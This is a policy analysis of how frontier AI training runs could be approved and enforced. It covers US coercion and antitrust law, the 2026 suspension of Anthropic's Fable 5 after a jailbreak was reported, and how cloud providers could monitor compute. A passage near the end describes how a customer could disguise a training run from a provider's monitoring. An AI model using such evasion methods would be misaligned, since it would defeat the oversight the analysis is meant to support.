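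The government has used this power for purposes other than weapons. The Federal Emergency Management Agency made an agreement on medical supplies during the pandemic, and in 2025 the Department of Energy set up a consortium of nuclear fuel companies under the same section. Both were mainly meant to increase supply. An agreement to withhold computing from a competitor's training run would fit the section less well, because the company it hurt would not be a party to it.

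Companies also have less general guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which officials say whether they currently intend to challenge a plan, but the letter does not prevent a private lawsuit.

Supporters of a specific antitrust exemption for AI safety argue that the threat of triple damages discourages companies from even discussing useful precautions. An exemption would let them agree on common tests without each fearing that a cautious rule would lose it business to rivals. Opponents reply that the companies with the most to gain from excluding newcomers would write the rule, as the gas industry allegedly did. They can also point out that competitors may already be allowed to share some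 safety information. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that sharing information on cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem if properly designed.

The disagreement is partly about what the companies would do. The case for requiring an exemption is much stronger if they agree to deny computing to anyone who fails a safety test than if they share the test's results. Such an agreement can keep a developer out of the market, whereas sharing results leaves each developer free to compete.

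### Review of the approval body in Britain

American lawsuits mostly concern the official's pressure or the intermediaries' agreement. British courts can also examine the approval body's decision. In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (decided in 1986, reported in 1987), Datafin, which was bidding for the printing company McCorquodale, complained that a rival bidder had acted in concert with others in breach of the Takeover Code. The Takeover Panel, which had no statutory power at the time, rejected the complaint.

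The Court of Appeal rejected the Panel's argument that the courts could not review a private body. The Panel performed a public function, the government had chosen to rely on it, and those who broke its rules faced serious consequences, some of them through public regulators. The court could therefore intervene if the Panel acted unfairly or misunderstood its own powers. It ruled against Datafin because the Panel had done neither, and said that courts should usually guide the Panel's future conduct rather than upset a takeover in progress.

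The ruling does not cover every powerful private body. In December 1992 the same court declined to review a decision of the Jockey Club, which controlled British horse racing, because the club was not part of any system of government regulation. Courts could probably review the decisions of a British approval body for AI training if ministers relied on it, but perhaps not if the industry had set it up alone.

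### A request to refuse training runs

Suppose a US official writes to the three largest cloud companies and asks them to refuse any unapproved training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that loses access to computing power as a result wants to sue.

An AI developer suing an official for pressuring intermediaries would first have to decide whether to claim that the official was suppressing speech. The federal appeals court in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But training is mostly arithmetic on data, and the courts have not settled whether it counts as expression. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

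After *Vullo*, the developer must show that the official meant to punish or suppress somebody's speech, but need not show that renting out chips is expressive. The official could fairly easily defend a request based only on the size of the run or on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer would have a strong case if the official withheld approval because of the political slant of a model's answers, or because the developer had criticised the government.

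The same letter could be lawful from one official and unlawful from another. An official at a testing institute with no power over cloud companies could publish a list of approved runs and explain why it mattered. An official who also decided on export licences or federal contracts would have to be more careful, particularly if they mentioned a pending application in the letter. An offer to close an unrelated investigation in return for cooperation would closely resemble the alleged bargain with Lloyd's.

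This is awkward for a voluntary approval regime, because intermediaries refuse profitable customers only if they expect to lose something by serving them. Where speech is at stake, the threat most likely to make a cloud company comply is also the most likely to be illegal. An official can still appeal to the company's reputation, and can probably say he will ask Congress for a law.

If the request did not involve speech, the official would have more freedom. The developer could still argue, as the payday lenders did, that it was cut off without a fair hearing, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. The June 2026 order on early access to models would not help the agency much, because it expressly does not authorise mandatory preclearance.

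Other legal questions would arise if the government wanted to see what customers were running. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) cites the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple help it open a suspect's iPhone. The FBI found another way in before a court could decide whether it could compel Apple to help. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio expect some companies to resist checks built into chips for similar reasons, though they note that the largest AI developers had been fairly willing to work with the government.

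The antitrust risk depends on whether the cloud companies act independently. A company that decides on its own to consult the official's list is generally within its rights. But courts can infer an agreement from similar responses to a shared request. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named all eight. The Supreme Court allowed an agreement to be inferred from the distributors' similar responses, since each knew the plan needed the others to take part. If three cloud companies received the same letter and stopped serving the same developer within a week, a court might draw a similar inference, particularly if they had discussed it.

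An open agreement would be riskier. The cloud companies control something that developers need, so they could not count on the lenient treatment given to the stationers' cooperative. Some of them also train models, which would let a refused developer argue, as Radiant Burners did, that its competitors were behind the refusal. An independent approval body with published criteria and a right of appeal would weaken that argument but not remove it. Cloud companies that wanted to promise one another that they would all refuse would be wise to get an exemption first.

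Section 708 is the most plausible existing route, since officials could argue that a model capable of serious cyberattacks threatens national defence. It would protect the companies from antitrust claims while they carried out the agreement, but an official could still face a claim that he had used the agreement to suppress speech. Section 708 also would not oblige any cloud company to join.

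## What approval do frontier AI developers seek today, and what makes them seek it?

As of early December 2026, American developers do not need permission to train frontier models, the most capable AI models. The largest developers let federal officials test their frontier models before release. A June 2026 executive order makes this testing voluntary. But ten days after President Trump signed the order, his Commerce Department used export law to force two finished models off the market.

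### The order of June 2026

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". According to the Federal Register text, the decision depends on a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities. A developer can ask officials whether a model still under development is likely to qualify. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. The 30 days therefore come before even a limited release, although news reports usually describe them as coming before public release.

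An earlier draft, rejected in May, would have given the government more time, up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off a first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

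The order doesn't provide for officials to approve or reject a model. Under the order, a developer could hand over a model, be told it was dangerous, and still release it on the thirty-first day. The order's statement that it authorizes no mandatory licence applies only to the section that creates the review, and a later section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including power over exports.

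### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the details of the review by the deadline at the start of August and explained them to companies at the White House on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta reportedly attended (TechCentral.ie). The White House has not published the framework. The order classifies the test and its threshold but not the framework, and an official told reporters that the framework's unclassified status did not mean the government would "broadcast" it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings.

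People who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026) said the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a "national security risk", but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the framework limits employees' access to the model and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, so no single office is responsible for the result. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests assess whether a model could be used for hacking. A model that was no use for hacking but very helpful to somebody making a biological weapon might never qualify for review.

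The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run them, and states that nothing in it restricts such models after release. One likely reason is competition with China, whose developers release many strong open models and would not have submitted them anyway. But a developer can't recall published parameters if a tester later finds a problem, so the case for testing before release is in one way stronger for open models than for closed ones. An American developer could also legally avoid the review by publishing its model's parameters, which would be expensive for a company that earns its money by selling access to its models, but much less so for one that earns its money elsewhere.

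Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a different complaint from smaller developers, who were not at the briefing and are frustrated at having to guess what the rules say. London's Capital Issues Committee similarly lost goodwill in 1915 by refusing applicants without publishing any criteria. Many small developers may never need to know the rules, because their models are probably not advanced enough to qualify.

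In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive". But as CBS News points out, neither the companies nor the government has to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place, so outsiders can't tell whether the review changed Astra or how many other models have been reviewed.

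### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and used classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to block requests that appeared to seek help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations, for use in finding and repairing weaknesses in their own software. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

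Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that got past Fable's safeguards. Senior officials heard about it on Thursday 11 June and spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe.

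At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Under the letter, the company needed a licence until further notice to let any foreign national use either model, and it risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reprinting Bloomberg). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff, because export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country.

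The letter did not stop Anthropic from serving Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. A developer that already knew its customers' nationality could have kept much of its American business, and the next developer to receive such a letter may have prepared for it.

### Amazon's part

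Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power, resells its models and has invested at least $13 billion in it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the directive followed a report by Amazon's researchers. The evidence that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter himself is good but comes from unnamed people. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports, citing two sources familiar with Amazon, that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials arranged for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's best models, not only Anthropic's.

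Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Politico reported that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the new model. If so, the company was less of an informer than the first reports suggested. At least five other companies also called officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, declined to confirm the Jassy report to a House committee and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global).

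In Kraakman's terms, Amazon behaved as a whistleblower. It reported what it had found, and the government acted on the report. No published account describes Amazon threatening to withhold computing. A regime like the one Britain used in 1915 would have needed Amazon to act as what Kraakman calls a bouncer, by withholding computing itself.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

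David Sacks, an adviser to the White House, gave the fullest public defence of the directive. He wrote that a partner both sides trusted had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises Sacks's account, in which the government then acted reluctantly. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and paused access. Kessler said the directive rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

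Officials were also uneasy about who had Mythos. They had approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, and the Washington Post reported that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. The additions included a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

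Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The demonstration it had seen found a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

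Anthropic later tested eight other models, some much weaker than Fable, and says that all eight could produce the one working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in Amazon's report. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company. She told Axios that the government's reaction seemed far out of proportion to the report.

Anthropic has the stronger argument about the jailbreak itself, since it made a claim that others can check and the government has published nothing to rebut it. But officials may have worried more about the next jailbreak. By Anthropic's own account, the model underneath Fable could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone who took that seriously would not be greatly reassured that the first people to get past the safeguards had found nothing new. Still, that worry justifies an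 urgent inquiry more easily than a 90-minute deadline, especially if the government had let the launch go ahead three days earlier.

Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic lay behind the directive. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose; it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, a former official in the same administration, said he couldn't tell whether the directive was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme hawkishness about security (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

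### The models' return

The government gave way in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations on an attached list. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", and noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day, about two and a half weeks after sales had stopped.

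Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also stops more harmless programming requests than the old one did and passes them to an older, weaker model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers found both sets extraordinarily strong.

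The company also made four promises about its future conduct:

- Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing for joint research.
- It will help to write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

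It is unclear how far Anthropic's promises were conditions for lifting the licence requirement. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic describes its promises as partly work it was already doing and partly new proposals. In either case, Anthropic had just lost its two best models and offered the government more than the government asks of anyone under the June order.

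### How voluntary is the review?

When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure. Another official had told Axios in June that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. A person familiar with the matter described this to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime."

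OpenAI's experience in the same month supports that description. The government asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first (DW). OpenAI complied but complained that such reviews were not sustainable, and it released the model more widely in July.

The June order sets *P*, the expected legal penalty in the first section's comparison, at zero. The export directive raised *P* for any developer that thinks it might receive a similar letter. Whether *P* now exceeds *A*, the burden of seeking approval, is less clear. A full review takes 30 days, while Fable was off the market for about 18. A developer that cared only about lost days would do better to skip the review, even if it were certain to suffer the same suspension. Developers that submit their models must therefore fear more than lost days, and they have reason to. Lutnick's letter had no end date, it cut off customers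 who had already built the model into their products, and it came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Developers also have motives other than fear of export controls. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source familiar with the discussions says the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Government testers may also find flaws that a developer would rather hear about in private. A company that wants Congress to legislate, as Anthropic says it does, can use the review to influence what a statute would require.

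The threat's first weakness is that cooperation did not protect Anthropic, which had worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch and lost the model anyway. A banker in the 1920s who held a letter of "no objection" from the State Department could sell his bonds without fear of a public rebuke. An AI developer gets no such letter, and Lutnick expressly kept the right to change his mind. If a review offers so little protection, a developer may decide it isn't worth a month's delay.

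The other weakness is legal. The regulation Lutnick relied on is aimed at military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but his letter covered every foreign national. A customer who sends Fable a question gets an answer and never receives the model itself, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. For these reasons Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing novel and uncertain. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the company with little to sue over. Anthropic obeyed immediately and negotiated. Most developers would probably do the same, since a lawsuit could easily outlast a model's commercial life, so controls like these can be quite effective even when their legal basis is doubtful.

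A developer that declines the review breaks no law, and most developers can decline freely because nobody is likely to ask for their models. For the few whose models match Mythos, the review is closer to a licence than the order's wording suggests, because officials can penalise refusal at their discretion and without warning. Congress refused Warburg his "big stick" in 1918, but the Commerce Department found a comparable threat in a law written for another purpose. Whether officials may use such a threat to obtain cooperation they cannot legally demand depends partly on the law of coercion, particularly if the target's speech has annoyed them.

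No intermediary enforces any of this. The government dealt directly with Anthropic, and the cloud companies that resold Fable stopped offering it only because Anthropic had withdrawn it.

### The September accord

The accord that six technology companies signed with Trump on 29 September is weaker still. The companies agreed to set up internal teams to monitor their models' capabilities, have an independent committee oversee those teams, and work with outside auditors. Trump called the agreement morally binding and praised self-regulation (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026)). It has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure, but no penalty.

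The accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review their compliance. These deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But the companies write the standards and hire the auditors themselves, which leaves the auditors open to capture.

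### Nothing before training

None of these arrangements requires a developer to get permission before starting a very large training run. In August, officials told companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so review usually begins after training ends. The export directive applied to models already on sale. The accord's internal controls might apply to a model still in training, and a company's own team could then recommend stopping the run, but the company would make the decision. The November rule on remote computing is about foreign customers.

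Export controls could disrupt training indirectly. Lutnick's letter kept Anthropic's foreign employees away from two finished models. A similar letter about an unfinished model, which the government has not tried, might keep them away from its parameters. That could badly slow training at a developer with many foreign researchers, but it would not forbid the remaining staff from continuing.

A review just before release can't prevent earlier harm, such as theft of the model or damage it causes while the developer uses it internally. A late objection also costs the developer more, a problem Breen's office avoided by reading film scripts before shooting began. By the time federal officials see a frontier model, the developer has paid for the training run, and its customers and investors are waiting for the product. Officials who find a problem then can ask for better safeguards, as they did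 with Fable, but they will find it much harder to argue that the developer should not have built the model.

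## Could cloud providers enforce a licence for training runs?

The company that rents out the chips learns about a frontier model much earlier than federal officials, who see it when it is nearly finished. A developer that wants tens of thousands of accelerators for several months usually has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff well in advance. If the provider asked to see an approval during those negotiations, it could hold up the training run before any work began, much as an investment bank could hold up a bond issue in 1918.

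Two proposals from 2023 and 2024 cover most of the detail of how cloud providers could enforce a licence for training runs. Both rely on a legal duty, so under a voluntary scheme providers would need another reason to enforce the licence.

### From knowing the customer to refusing it

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, wanted the US government to make compute providers identify their largest AI customers. Export controls at the time stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips but not from renting them. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting, which they thought would take business from American providers and encourage China to build its own supply. They preferred supervision because a provider can shut off a rented chip at any time, but nobody can recall an exported one.

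Their scheme would apply only above a threshold of total FLOP. They suggested starting at the level used to train models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Above that level, the provider would collect the customer's registration papers and the names of its directors and owners, and check them against government registers. It would ask what the computing was for and whether the customer meant to sublet it. It would also report customers that fitted a "high-risk" profile, such as those whose source of money was unclear. Another suggested warning sign was a request for much more computing than the current leading models needed, though a legitimate developer planning its next model could make the same request.

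The checks identify a customer without approving what it does. Egan and Heim saw them as a basis for later rules, such as security standards that a customer would have to meet before getting the chips. They also wanted regulators to be able to order a provider to pause or end its service.

The scheme borrows from banking, but banks long neglected even a legal duty to report, so cloud companies may well neglect a voluntary request. American banks were required by law to report large cash transactions from the early 1970s, but regulators did not enforce the law, so few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

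Heim and colleagues, a group that included Egan, later gave compute providers four roles.

| Role | What the provider does | How feasible it was in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects the data centre, the network and customers' models from theft | Adequate against opportunists, but not against hackers working for a government |
| Record keeping | Keeps data on who used how much computing | Highly feasible, since providers already do it |
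| Verifying | Confirms who the customer is, what kind of work it is running and how many FLOP it has used | Probably feasible for very large jobs, but not for details of the data or code |
| Enforcing | Limits, suspends or refuses service | Easy for a whole account, but not yet possible for one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data |

As an enforcer, a provider could withhold computing power for a run above the threshold until the developer proved that it had notified the government or obtained approval. Heim and colleagues add that providers could write safety conditions into their own terms of service without waiting for a law. This is the closest either proposal comes to a voluntary approval regime. They suggest that providers might set such conditions out of a commitment to ethical standards, but providers would also have a large financial incentive not to.

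### The rule proposed in 2024

In January 2024, the US government proposed giving cloud companies part of this job. The Department of Commerce's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), covered American providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning raw computing that customers use for their own purposes. It was based on President Trump's order of 19 January 2021 and President Biden's AI order of October 2023.

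The proposed rule would have required providers and their foreign resellers to keep a written programme for identifying foreign customers. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a provider would also have had to report any deal with a foreigner that it knew could result in the training of a large model with potential uses in malicious hacking. A provider would have counted as knowing this if it was aware of a high probability or had deliberately looked away. A provider would have had 30 days to drop a foreign reseller that it knew had not corrected its failings (Cleary Gottlieb). The Commerce Secretary could have exempted some providers and imposed prohibitions or conditions on customers from particular countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*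 (2024).

None of this amounted to a licence for training, because a foreign customer could have trained a very large model as long as the provider reported it. The rule did not cover American developers, who reported their own large runs to the government under Biden's order. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to keep records on American developers too, so that somebody could check those reports.

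The industry disliked the rule's breadth, because it would have required providers to identify every foreign customer, even those renting a single small server. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that the definition of covered services had no coherent scope and that the rule did not say clearly enough what an acceptable identification programme would involve. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the think tank ITIF, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. A scheme limited to frontier training would avoid much of the objection to breadth, because it would affect only a few customers.

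The Department of Commerce (2024) took comments on its proposed rule until 29 April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. In March 2025, AGORA's database of AI laws still classed it as a proposal (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order, which is the basis for identifying customers, survives. A presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists it among the measures taken under an emergency that Trump was extending. The November 2026 rule on remote computing also has a know-your-customer element, but it concerns customers linked to China and certain other countries (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)).

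### How many chips a large run needs

The number of chips that a run needs follows from its size, the speed of each chip and the time available:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds).

The H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre GPU, has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If a developer achieves 40% of that speed in practice (40% utilisation), one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in Biden's order, therefore needs about 29,000 H100s to finish in that time.

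| Size of run | H100s needed for 100 days | Chip-hours | Rent at an assumed $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 6.9 million | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 69 million | $139 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 289,000 | 694 million | $1.4 billion |

These figures depend on the assumptions. Heim and colleagues say that 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but the speed used here gives about 38,000. Newer chips are faster, so fewer are needed for the same work. An approval body should therefore set its threshold in FLOP and let providers convert it into chips of each type.

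Biden's order also required companies to report the existence of computing clusters with a top speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster just below that limit could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days at 40% utilisation. An approval regime that covered only clusters of reportable size would therefore miss many that were big enough for the runs it was meant to license.

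### A run from declaration to suspension

Nobody has tried such a procedure, but the two proposals describe most of its parts. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 42 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 10²⁶ FLOP by the rule of thumb for language models.

Several weeks before it needs the chips, the developer sends the approval body a declaration of the run's planned size, the dates, the provider, and the precautions against theft and misuse. If satisfied, the approval body issues an approval with a reference number, an expiry date and a ceiling of perhaps 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves room for restarts.

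The provider doesn't let any customer have more than 5,000 linked H100s unless the customer has an approval or signs a statement that it will not train a model above the threshold. With 5,000 H100s, a customer would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Before allocating the cluster, the provider confirms the approval's reference number with the approval body, since a customer could forge a letter. The provider doesn't need to see the declaration behind the approval, which matters if it competes with the customer.

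Once the run begins, the provider estimates the FLOP used from the chips and hours billed. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that had rented 29,000 H100s for supposedly smaller jobs would set off the warnings on about day 50 and day 80. An unapproved run would be well advanced by then, so the check before allocation matters more.

The running total can also cause false alarms, because developers experiment and restart failed runs. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model may take two to four times as much computing as its training run. A customer whose largest run used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore rent 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in all and cross the threshold, even though no single run came near it. The provider would have to ask for evidence that the computing was used for separate jobs.

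If the customer exceeds its ceiling or has lied about its work, the provider can slow or stop the job. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, so a suspended run can resume later. But 29,000 idle chips at $2 an hour cost about $1.4 million a day, and somebody has to pay that bill if the suspension was a mistake. The provider will want its contract to allow suspension, and the developer will want an appeal within days.

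Checkpoints also weaken the sanction, because a developer that has copied its latest checkpoint can look for another provider and resume training from it. The approval body would need to tell other providers about the suspension. Otherwise, the first provider would lose a customer without stopping the run.

### What the provider can see

A cloud provider already has the data it needs for the simplest check, because billing requires it to know which chips a customer ordered, how they were connected and how long the customer used them. Heim and colleagues consider this information very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify. A provider can use it to calculate an upper limit on the size of any run, but it doesn't show what the chips were doing.

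Other measurements help distinguish training from other work. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside internet. A service that answers users' questions has much more outside traffic, and its load presumably rises and falls with demand. In interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collected such measurements to improve their services.

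Research on automatic classification looks promising, but the conditions were easier than cloud providers would face. In one experiment, software identified which of ten model designs an AI job used with 95% accuracy. In such studies, researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool them.

Even with 95% accuracy, most of a provider's warnings could be false in a real data centre. Suppose it examines 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs above the threshold, and its software misclassifies 5% of each kind. The software would correctly flag 19 of the 20 training runs but also flag 49 harmless jobs. Filtering by size first would help a great deal, because very few customers rent 29,000 chips and the provider could ask each of them what they were doing.

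A customer can try to disguise training, for example by adding fake outside traffic or by making its chips work less regularly. This wastes computing power. If the disguise cut utilisation from 40% to 32%, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 36,000 H100s instead of 29,000, and the rent would rise by about $35 million. A developer that expected to produce a valuable model might pay that. The normal pattern of training will also change as methods change, so providers would have to keep updating their software.

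Privacy becomes a serious problem only when the approval body wants to know more than a training run's size and type. To confirm which data a developer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, a provider would currently have to look at the customer's code or data, which Heim and colleagues consider unacceptable. They hope that *confidential computing* will provide an alternative, in which special hardware would hide the code and data from the provider but reliably confirm a single fact, such as a test result. In 2024 nobody had proved these methods in large commercial training runs.

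Foreign customers also worry that governments may use the same access for spying. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to access more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Data about companies has less legal protection than data about individuals, but a foreign developer may still prefer a provider that doesn't report to the US government.

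All this favours a narrow check. A provider can tell fairly reliably when a customer has rented enough computing for a very large run, and can confirm in minutes whether the run has been approved, but it is poorly placed to judge whether the run is safe.

### Developers that own their computers

A provider's refusal affects only developers that rent computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented theirs. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for years, and by the end of 2025 it had also signed large contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon. Anthropic has used Amazon and Google, and in November 2025 it agreed to buy computing power from Microsoft as well.

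Google and Meta train mainly in their own data centres, and xAI built its own in Memphis, Tennessee, so these three largely do not depend on outside providers. The other two of these five American developers depend heavily on them, though Anthropic has announced plans for its own data centres, which would make it less dependent.

That division would make a voluntary regime unfair as well as incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic would need approval before a large run, while Google, Meta and xAI could start when they liked. Members of the London Stock Exchange resented a similar arrangement in 1918, when outside brokers took business the members had given up. Developers that rent data centres would have another reason to build their own, and the regime would control less each time one did.

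Hollywood's studios did enforce the Production Code against their own films, but each needed the others' films and cinemas. Google needs no computing from Amazon or Microsoft to train its Gemini models, so those companies could not punish it in the same way for approving its own runs.

### Providers with a stake in the model

The largest providers also have financial reasons to favour or obstruct particular developers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Google also competes with Anthropic, and Amazon and Microsoft develop their own models. A provider might overlook a missing approval if the run would benefit a company it has invested in, or be stricter than necessary with a rival. Heim and colleagues worried mainly about leniency, because a provider and a developer that both profit from rapid progress have unusually strong reasons to agree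 on false reports.

Amazon's June 2026 report on Fable is a partial exception, because Amazon partly owned the developer it reported on. But reporting a fault hurt Amazon much less than refusing to supply computing would have.

Even a provider without any investment would lose $139 million in revenue, at the assumed rent, by refusing one run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If 30% of that were profit, it would give up about $42 million. An official who had a 10% chance of noticing and punishing the deal would then have to threaten a loss of more than $420 million to make refusal worthwhile. Visa and MasterCard gave up at most about $4 million a year when they dropped Backpage, so their quick surrender to a sheriff is weak evidence of how a cloud company would treat a major AI customer.

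Heim and colleagues propose several remedies, including a whistleblower scheme, direct inspections, licences for the providers themselves, and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of the developers they serve. Most of these need a statute. In a voluntary regime, a provider could let an outside auditor compare its billing records with its electricity use and chip purchases, but a provider with something to hide could decline.

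### Buying instead of renting

A developer that doesn't want to ask for approval can buy its own chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 29,000 H100s would cost about $870 million, over six times the rent for one run. But the developer can reuse them, and if it kept them busy, the saved rent would cover their price in about 21 months, before counting electricity, buildings and staff. Owning chips is therefore an affordable way to avoid the regime for a company that trains models continuously, but probably not for one that wants to train a single model.

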